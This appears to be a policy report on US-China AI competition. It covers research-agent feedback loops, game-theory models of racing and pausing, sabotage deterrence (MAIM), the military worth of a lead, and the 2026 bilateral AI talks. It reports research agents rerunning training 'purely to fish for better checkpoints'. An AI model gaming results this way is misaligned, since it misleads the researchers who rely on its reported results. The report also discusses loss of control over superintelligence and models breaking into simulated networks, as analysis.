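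## Could agents that do AI research break a steady lag?

Agents that do AI research could break a steady lag if having better agents speeds up American research by more than being behind speeds up Chinese research. Agents already seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic considerably. A rough estimate puts their effect below the level at which the gap would keep widening, but not far enough below to rule that out.

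### How agents help to build their successors

A researcher who wants to improve a model writes code to try an idea, trains a small model with and without the change, checks whether the difference is real, and decides what to try next. Agents can write the code, start the training runs and sort through the results. If this helps a company finish its next model sooner, it can then use a better agent to develop the model after that. In the extreme case, which developers call recursive self-improvement, a model designs its successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that the company hasn't reached this point and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable.

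Developers in both countries use agents, so some of the benefit raises the speed of American progress, g, and of China's own progress, h, together. The gap changes because American developers get extra help from having better agents. If that extra help is a times the gap G, the catch-up model becomes

dG/dt = g − h + (a − k)G

If a is smaller than k, the rate at which spillovers help the follower, the gap settles at (g − h) / (k − a). If a is larger than k, the gap grows faster as it widens.

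The table keeps the earlier illustrative values (g = 14, h = 6 and k = 1) and starts from a steady gap of 8 points.

| a | Steady gap (points) | Gap after one year | Gap after three years | Lag after one year (months) | Lag after three years (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 0.5 | 16 | 11 | 14 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 1 | none | 16 | 32 | 6.9 | 8.9 |
| 1.5 | none | 24 | 92 | 6.8 | 8.8 |

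The lag in months is nearly the same whether the gap in points settles or keeps growing. In the last row, American models are 92 points ahead after three years, but the frontier is moving so fast that it gained those points in under nine months.

Those figures are based on the assumption that spillovers can grow without limit. If spillovers can add at most 10 points a year, as in the earlier example of a ceiling, the gap keeps widening indefinitely once a exceeds 0.2. With a = 0.5, the gap reaches 24 points and the lag 12 months after three years, and both keep growing.

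### Signs that research is speeding up

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours. METR had added much longer tasks because its old set gave unreliable results above 16 hours.

The original trend was a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, horizons grow eightfold in a year, and with a doubling every 3.6 months they grow tenfold. In a runaway, the doubling time would keep shrinking, but the change from 4 to 3.6 months is too small to show that. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty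 about how long the tasks take people, and found that the doubling time moved by up to 10 percent, depending on the method.

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) calculated that going from a time horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The doubling time can therefore change even if models' underlying ability improves at a constant rate.

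More direct evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on both released and unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

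The estimate relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other analysis methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included every developer's models, the figure fell to 1.4.

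METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. But outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These figures give a very rough estimate of *a*. If Anthropic's scores used to rise 14 points a year, they now rise about 27. AI accounts for 80% of the extra 13 points, or about 10 points a year. Anthropic's agents also improved by about 27 points over that year, so each point of improvement added a little under 0.4 points a year to the speed of research, making *a* about 0.4.

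This assumes that AI contributed almost nothing before October 2025 and a constant 10 points a year since. If its contribution instead rose steadily from zero and averaged 10, it is now 20, and a is about 0.75. With METR's lower figure of 1.4 times the old speed, the first method gives only 0.2.

All three values are below k = 1, so the gap would widen and then settle. But that value of k is only illustrative. If k is really 0.5, or if American developers lower it to 0.5 by stopping distillation, the middle of this range is close to the point where the gap would keep widening without limit. The estimate could also be too high, since Chinese developers get some of the same help whenever they can use a public American agent.

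### More code, but not always better research

Anthropic says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, and that Claude writes over 80 percent of the company's production code, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports. Anthropic also gives each new model the same program for training a small AI model and asks for a faster version. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

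Agents that produce eight times as much code speed up research by less than eight times, because coding is only part of the work. If coding takes 40 percent of a project's time and agents do it eight times as fast, the project still takes 65 percent as long as before, a speed-up of about 1.5 times. Even instant coding would raise that only to about 1.7. Any larger gain has to come from the rest of the work, such as choosing what to try and interpreting the results.

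Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) tested whether agents could do a whole research project. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published but that the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Each agent had no internet access and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, roughly four GPUs running for a month. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5's brought no improvement.

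Sol's score would have been 35 percent without an adjustment for how much its method slowed training, and the improvement seems to have come from older techniques that Sol copied. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described these runs in its working notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", according to a summary by Owen and Bye (2026). A person would have to check every result, which would take away much of the time saved.

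Newer models did better but had probably memorized the published method from their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, and Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up. Neither matched the original, so they also had difficulty implementing a known idea. This is only one research problem, and a method that took experts months to find is a high standard.

In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues published a study in which agents worked on two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both resulting papers. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the two cases, argues that the usual benchmarks are a poor measure of this kind of work because their tasks are narrow and the results are easy to check.

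METR found a similar weakness in its November update. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Even on Epoch AI's ordinary office work, none of six models met the standard it expects of an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

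However, agents' judgement is improving. Anthropic showed models records of research sessions that ended just before the researcher took a wrong turn. Mythos Preview picked a better next step 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. Agents can also affect the lag without replacing researchers. METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for a company where people still choose the research directions.

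### What could weaken the feedback

Experiments need chips, so a company that can run 100 experiments a month can still test only 100 ideas if its agents suggest 1,000. The gain then depends on whether the agents pick better ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the strongest version of this limit is ruled out because Anthropic's research pace doubled without a matching acceleration in computing power. Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could still slow progress later. Some methods may also work only in very large training runs, so researchers can't discover them through small experiments.

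The easiest improvements also tend to come first. Suppose each additional point on the index takes 5 percent more research work than the last one, but makes agents only 3 percent more productive. After ten points, the next point takes about 20 percent longer than the first did. If each point instead makes agents 7 percent more productive, the next point takes about 17 percent less time than the first. Progress slows or speeds up depending on a difference of a few percentage points, and nobody has measured these rates well. Ho and Whitfill, who study this question at Epoch AI, think the existing debate relies on shakier data than most people realise and that experiments are the best way to improve it.

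Davidson thinks the evidence is inconclusive on whether progress would keep accelerating once AI does all the research. Even if it didn't, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast. If both countries fully automated their research at the same time, the lag in months could stay the same or shrink. If the United States did so first, the lag would grow until Chinese developers automated their research too.

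Finally, discoveries leak whether a person or an agent made them, so faster American research also gives Chinese developers more to learn from. This is why the lags in the table stay under nine months even as the gap grows.

### Models that only their developer can use

A company can use its best agent for research before anyone outside can query it. During that time, a rival can't distill the agent or use it to do research, so *k* is reduced while the developer benefits from *a*.

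A head start of six weeks, like the one Anthropic's staff had with Mythos Preview, makes little difference, but a longer one could. Suppose American companies kept each model to themselves for six months, so that the best public model was always 7 points below the best internal one, and Chinese developers could learn only from public models. With k = 1 and no help from agents, the gap between the two countries' internal models would settle at 15 points instead of 8. With a = 0.5, it would settle at 30 instead of 16. (This overstates the effect, since some knowledge leaks before a release.)

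Secrecy about methods has the same effect. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently believes rivals could use what its staff know about speeding up research. But competition for customers gives each American developer a strong reason to release its best agent.

### Do Chinese developers use research agents too?

Chinese developers have capable agents of their own. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, ran experiments on its walking simulator, the kind of work a research assistant does. And if Anthropic is right that Chinese developers have used Claude to grade answers and write practice tasks, American agents already help build Chinese models.

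These examples show that agents contribute to Chinese AI development, but not how much they speed it up. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, and its estimate doesn't necessarily apply to Moonshot, whose agents are weaker on long tasks and have fewer chips to run on.

The shortage of chips may hold Chinese companies back more as research becomes more automated. Until now, a Chinese company could partly make up for having fewer chips by hiring excellent engineers. If agents do most of the engineering, a company's research labour will also depend on its chips. A company with a seventh of its rival's computing power could then run only a seventh as many experiments and a seventh as many equally demanding agents. But the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so all Chinese developers can use the best of them for research without permission from an American company.

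### How soon would a runaway show?

Public data would probably reveal a moderate runaway only after about two years. In the table, the gap after one year is 16 points if a = 1 and 11 points if a = 0.5. The uncertainty in one model's score can be as large as that 5-point difference. After two years, the gaps are 24 and 13 points, which are much easier to tell apart. A strong runaway, with a = 1.5, would produce a gap of 24 points in the first year.

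A runaway would also show up first in the gap, which is easier to dispute than the lag because it depends on how Epoch AI spaces its scale.

Past experience suggests a similar delay. Epoch AI dated the previous acceleration in its index to April 2024, using data that ran to December 2025, 20 months later. It dated a 40 percent acceleration in METR's time horizons to October 2024, so the apparent starting point depends on the measure. Epoch AI also cautions that progress sped up mostly on measures of programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically, so other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

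Unreleased models make the delay longer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that Anthropic's public models alone could appear to show one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. In his view, the acceleration becomes clear only when the internal models are included. He says that simply extending the trend leads to full self-improvement in less than a year, though he accepts that the estimates could be wrong or that research could hit a bottleneck.

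Companies' public statements don't fully make up for the missing data. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company gave a central estimate just below a doubling in a private version that METR read, and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR published the review in November, almost four months after the mid-July date.

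Governments may have to decide before the evidence is clear. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Each may also fear that the other is about to pull away, even if neither can.

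## Would either government gain by racing, holding back or sabotage?

A government gains by racing if it expects the winner to get lasting power over the loser and thinks the risk of losing control of the technology is small. If it thinks that risk is large, it does better to hold back, provided its rival holds back too. Threats of sabotage might slow a race but probably can't stop one reliably.

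### What each government wants

In April 2026 testimony to Congress, published by Brookings, Kyle Chan said Chinese policymakers want AI to be a general-purpose technology that improves factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. He said they aren't trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work. Robots and other machines that use AI are a major priority in China's latest five-year plan and a key target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. Chan attributes these aims partly to Chinese companies' lack of the chips and capital needed for an all-out race to AGI.

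Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence, or AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental work (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, 2026). China's military and security agencies also want AI for attack and defence.

Many people in Washington describe AI as a race with one winner. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in 2024 that the government fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump has proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues recount. Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, calls the goal of winning this race "breakaway" dominance. Its supporters expect a large technical lead to give the United States general power over China and to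 spread American values.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, thinks the race is largely an American story. He called it "the most dangerous fiction" in the title of a 2025 paper. Rendall and colleagues also think China doesn't yet appear intent on racing to superintelligence. Abiri writes in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that the story is useful to American companies that want less regulation. OpenAI, for example, warned the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

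However, public plans are weak evidence about secret projects, and Beijing could change its aims if it came to see second place as dangerous. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh finds it plausible that AI will at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025).

### The same choice as two different games

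Suppose each government can either race towards superintelligence or hold back, and gives each outcome a score. The scores in the table are invented, and the American score comes first in each pair.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| United States races | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 8 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and mutual racing is its only stable outcome. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each government would gain by breaking it.

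Now suppose both governments believe that any race, whether one side or both take part, has a 10 percent chance of ending in loss of control over a superintelligence. That would lower each government's payoff by 30 points, so each government's expected payoff falls by 3 points in every outcome where either races.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
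| United States races | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

The United States now does better by holding back if China does too, but it still does better by racing if China races, because holding back alone wouldn't remove the danger. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, and each settles for a hare if he doubts the other will help.

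Holding back can require a lot of trust. If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 6q − 3(1 − q) and racing is worth 5q + (1 − q), so holding back is better only if q is above 80 percent. If the disaster would subtract 50 points, the threshold falls to 57 percent.

Researchers disagree about which game the governments are in. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, analyses the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each government gains by racing whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it could trust the other to do the same. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first, and that these same assumptions imply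 a race would increase the risk of war between great powers, loss of control of the AI and damage to liberal democracy. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also finds that adding shared catastrophic risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

If Chan is right about Beijing's aims, China may not want the prize enough to race. In the first table, the United States would race anyway, because racing would give it 8 rather than 6. In the second, it would hold back only if it believed that China was doing so too, so a mistaken belief that China is racing could keep the United States racing.

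### How large must the danger be?

Roussel and colleagues calculated when a temporary pause would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance of disaster. If a state that pauses wins, the win is safe. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a disaster is worth −C to both. W is the winner's advantage, so W = 1 means the loser gets nothing.

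If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause too when

C ≥ W(1 − e^(−B))(1 − P)/r − 1

Here r is the risk of disaster from racing, P is the state's chance of winning when both choose the same policy, and B measures how much speed racing adds. If its rival is racing, the state does best to pause when

C ≥ (1 − r)W(e^B − 1)(1 − P)/r − 1

If the rivals are equal and W = 1, r = 0.15 and B = 1.5, racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The two thresholds are then 1.6 and 8.9. Below 1.6, both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma. Above 8.9, each would pause whatever the other did. The first threshold is fairly low. At that point, the gap in value between losing the race and losing control is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing the race.

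The thresholds change when one state is ahead. The table applies the same formulas to larger leads.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose the same policy | Both race | Both race or both pause | Leader pauses and follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | C below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 75% | C below 2.9 | 2.9 to 3.9 | Never | Above 3.9 |
| 90% | C below 1.0 | Never | 1.0 to 3.7 | Above 3.7 |

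A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing, since a follower that pauses will probably lose. That could be a serious problem for any agreement that freezes an American lead. In 1946, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work. According to a study reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable.

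The result depends heavily on a government's beliefs. If it thinks racing carries a 5 percent risk instead of 15, the first threshold for equal rivals rises from 1.6 to 2.9. If the loser would keep 30 percent of the value of a safe win, the threshold falls to 0.8. For leaders who regard domination by a rival as almost as bad as human extinction, C is close to zero, so they would race.

The model favors a pause because it assumes that pausing removes all the risk and that one side then wins safely. A real pause might leave much of the risk in place. Roussel and colleagues also describe one variable as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas the two states' chances of winning always add to 100 percent, so one of them always builds it. They acknowledge that real governments can respond to each other over time, that a losing state might keep building, and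 that elections can pull leaders away from the national interest.

The cited evidence that governments are taking the danger more seriously is also incomplete. It includes open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Biden's executive order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. None of this shows how China's leaders would weigh losing control of AI against losing the race.

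### How rivalry cuts precautions

Governments can also race more or less carefully. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman let each team choose a level of caution from 0 to 1. A team slows down by an amount equal to its level of caution, and the winner's level is the probability that everyone avoids disaster. The teams also have a level of enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where losing is as bad as disaster.

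Suppose two teams know each other's abilities and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own caution to just below s − d, which is then its chance of winning safely. If it accepts defeat, its payoff is s(1 − e). The follower stays behind as long as

s − d ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ d/e

The leader can therefore set its caution as high as d/e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, caution is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. If either the lead doubles or the enmity halves, caution rises to 0.6 and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why a close race is dangerous. If China caught up completely, neither side could take precautions without falling behind.

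A steady American lead would give American companies some room for caution, if they chose to use it. Safety testing seems to delay their releases by about a month, and with a lead of four to eight months they could accept that delay and still be ahead. But a government that wants to lengthen the lead may see that month as time lost.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that knowing more about a rival's progress can make the race more dangerous, because each team can work out how much caution it has to give up. This is a problem for deterring a race with threats, which works only if each rival can see what the other is doing.

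### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

A government that doesn't trust its rival to hold back could threaten to wreck the rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that tries to get sole control of superintelligence expects its rivals to disrupt the attempt. The threats range from covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. If both governments believe these threats, neither has a reason to make the attempt.

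The name Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power can retaliate after an attack. Under MAIM, however, a state would attack before its rival finishes its AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

#### Can rivals see progress?

Hendrycks and Khoja think the United States and China can detect each other's AI projects, because data centres are too large and give off too much heat to hide easily, and most AI companies' security is too weak to keep out a powerful state's spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* describes poor visibility as a critical weakness of deterrence by sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that even if a project is out in the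 open, a rival may not be able to tell how dangerous its AI is.

METR's experience supports the doubters. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR got widely varying estimates of how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence agency might steal other data, but it would have the same trouble interpreting it.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that threats would persuade rivals to accept inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) objects that this is circular, since a government would need the inspections to know when to carry out its threat.

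#### Is the trigger clear?

Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research, in which a large fleet of agents develops its successors without people, as the main trigger. Wildeford and Delaney expect a rival to approach this point in steps too small to justify an attack. That seems likely, because agents already speed up research at Anthropic while people choose its direction, and it would be hard to name the day people stopped choosing it.

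Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threshold can still deter. No cyberattack has taken down the American power grid, even though the United States has never said exactly which attacks would bring a nuclear response. But a company can automate its research without any outward sign, whereas everyone would notice a national blackout.

Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene, but David Abecassis, another critic, thinks it could take days or weeks.

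#### Would sabotage stop the project?

MIRI thinks sabotage would only delay a rival's AI project. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so they can go back to one from before the damage. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. In two war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but the projects continued more slowly.

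The threat of delay may not be enough to deter a government from racing. Suppose superintelligence is worth 10 points to a government and costs 2 to develop, and a rival's sabotage stops the project with probability p. Racing is then worth 10(1 − p) − 2 on average, so the government will stay out only if sabotage works more than 80 percent of the time. If the attack also does 5 points of damage to other things the government values, whether or not it stops the project, that threshold falls to 30 percent. Wider attacks are therefore a stronger deterrent, but they are much more likely to start a war.

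Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. A government that insisted on racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, and its refusal to negotiate would warn others of its intentions. This is a smaller benefit than a stable equilibrium in which nobody races.

#### Would the victim retaliate?

A government will hesitate to sabotage a rival's project if it fears retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. If Washington expected them to make that choice, it wouldn't take their threat of sabotage seriously.

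Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile strikes. Under MAIM, governments would therefore avoid protecting their data centres too heavily. But AI companies need good security to keep criminals and other states from stealing their models.

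Governments also have milder ways to hold a rival back. American chip controls already slow Chinese developers. A defender of MAIM, replying to Wildeford and Delaney, counted stealing a model's weights as a kind of sabotage because it narrows the gap between the two countries. Chip controls and theft are unlikely to start a war, but they would not reliably stop a project that already had its chips.

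MIRI would set the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which are easier to observe than a model's abilities. This would delay some benefits of advanced AI. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, prefers mutual restraint and resilience to threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare for advanced AI whatever course it takes, partly by developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. A government can do this without its rival's agreement. In the moratorium model, preparing would reduce the harm from coming second and so make a pause less risky.

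### What is a lead of months worth militarily?

The case for racing depends on how much power a lead would bring. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that if AI begins to improve itself rapidly, "a lead of mere months could be decisive". Amadori and colleagues set out the reasoning behind this view, in which the leader's agents speed up its AI research, so the gap keeps growing. The agents also design better weapons, drones and missile defences, until the leader can disarm its rivals with little harm to itself.

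In cybersecurity, a few months can already make a large difference. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the best models in the world in July, had never succeeded. Chinese agents have been much weaker at this, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. If only one country's agents can break into such networks, that country has an option its rival lacks, and it can use new software almost immediately.

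The test doesn't show what would happen against a prepared enemy, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The advantage may not last long. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind on cybersecurity, a Chinese developer could match GPT-6 Astra's September abilities by about April 2027. In the meantime, American companies can use the same agents to find and repair software flaws, though repairs to widely used software also protect its Chinese users.

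Wildeford and Delaney add that China might steal a leading model, or protect its nuclear forces well enough to keep them usable even while behind in AI. Some analysts fear that AI could find hidden submarines or build a missile defence that stops every missile. James Fearon, a political scientist cited by Rendall and colleagues, argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures. As long as some nuclear weapons would survive a first strike, neither country can dictate to the other just by having a better cyberweapon.

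The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons for four years, as Drexel points out, and that didn't bring lasting dominance over the Soviet Union. This also gives some reason to doubt that a seven-month lead in AI, about a seventh as long, would bring lasting dominance over China. Abiri argues that giving up safety for speed makes no sense when advantages disappear within months. Any single model's advantage does disappear that quickly, but American developers have stayed ahead for years by releasing a new model before China caught up.

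Armed forces also take time to adopt what developers invent. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) suggest that, to exploit AI, the American military might have to change important parts of how it traditionally operates. Suppose American developers produce an agent for planning drone operations seven months before Chinese developers do. If the American military takes three years to adopt its agent and the Chinese military takes two, China will have its agent in service five months before the United States. A lead in development matters most where adoption is quick, as in hacking and intelligence analysis, and least where a country has to build weapons and retrain its forces.

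Restraint becomes much easier if a lead of months is worth little. In the moratorium model, suppose the loser keeps 70 percent of the value of a safe win, so W is 0.3. Equal rivals could then sustain a mutual pause even if they thought losing control was no worse than total defeat. Each would also pause against a racing rival once C passed about 2, down from 8.9. But these thresholds depend on each government's beliefs. If leaders in Washington or Beijing expect a lead of a few months to be decisive, they will act as if W were 1, and the other side has to plan for that.

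## What have the two governments agreed about AI?

In 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold regular talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. They have published no limits on what either country may build, and none of their published promises is legally binding.

### Beijing in May

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presents Trump's mid-May visit to Beijing mainly as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry, within a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the presidents had discussed AI and agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue about it, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*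 calls the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", because both governments claimed stability but meant different things by it.

Officials had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. That November, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators are the main coordinators of the new round because they already meet often, and the talks will probably lean towards export controls and the governance of models.

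### Washington in September

The American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The alerts would cover incidents that threaten national security (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The talks left out chip export controls, which Fudan had expected them to cover, and Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted the proposal (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

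Early on 24 September, before meeting Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)). At the summit, Xi urged safeguards that would keep AI under human control (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)).

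The White House published its account late on 25 September and China's State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| Subject | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
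| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Warnings | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The two texts are so alike that officials probably negotiated them together. The American text uses "super intelligence" as Trump's preferred name for AI, not to refer to machines that far surpass people. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in the Chinese text. China's Foreign Ministry said that it "respects" Trump's choice and "attaches importance" to it, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

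More importantly, the governments haven't explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear what each government would tell the other.

China's Foreign Ministry also announced that the two sides would sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) describes the ministry's one-page statement as light on details. The memorandum isn't specifically about AI, but it could matter if an AI system caused a military scare.

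### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue's purpose. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account doesn't mention the AI dialogue, the incident channel or military decisions. The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for their overall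 relationship.

The phrase "minimum guardrails" comes from an interview Trump gave NBC after the meeting, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said that he and Xi both thought it good to have at least minimum guardrails but hadn't discussed what the minimum would be, so the phrase has no agreed content. BigGo Finance's article converts its dollar figures into yen and may be a translation, so Trump's exact words are uncertain.

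Bessent was more specific the next day, telling the American channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But he then said that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person involved.

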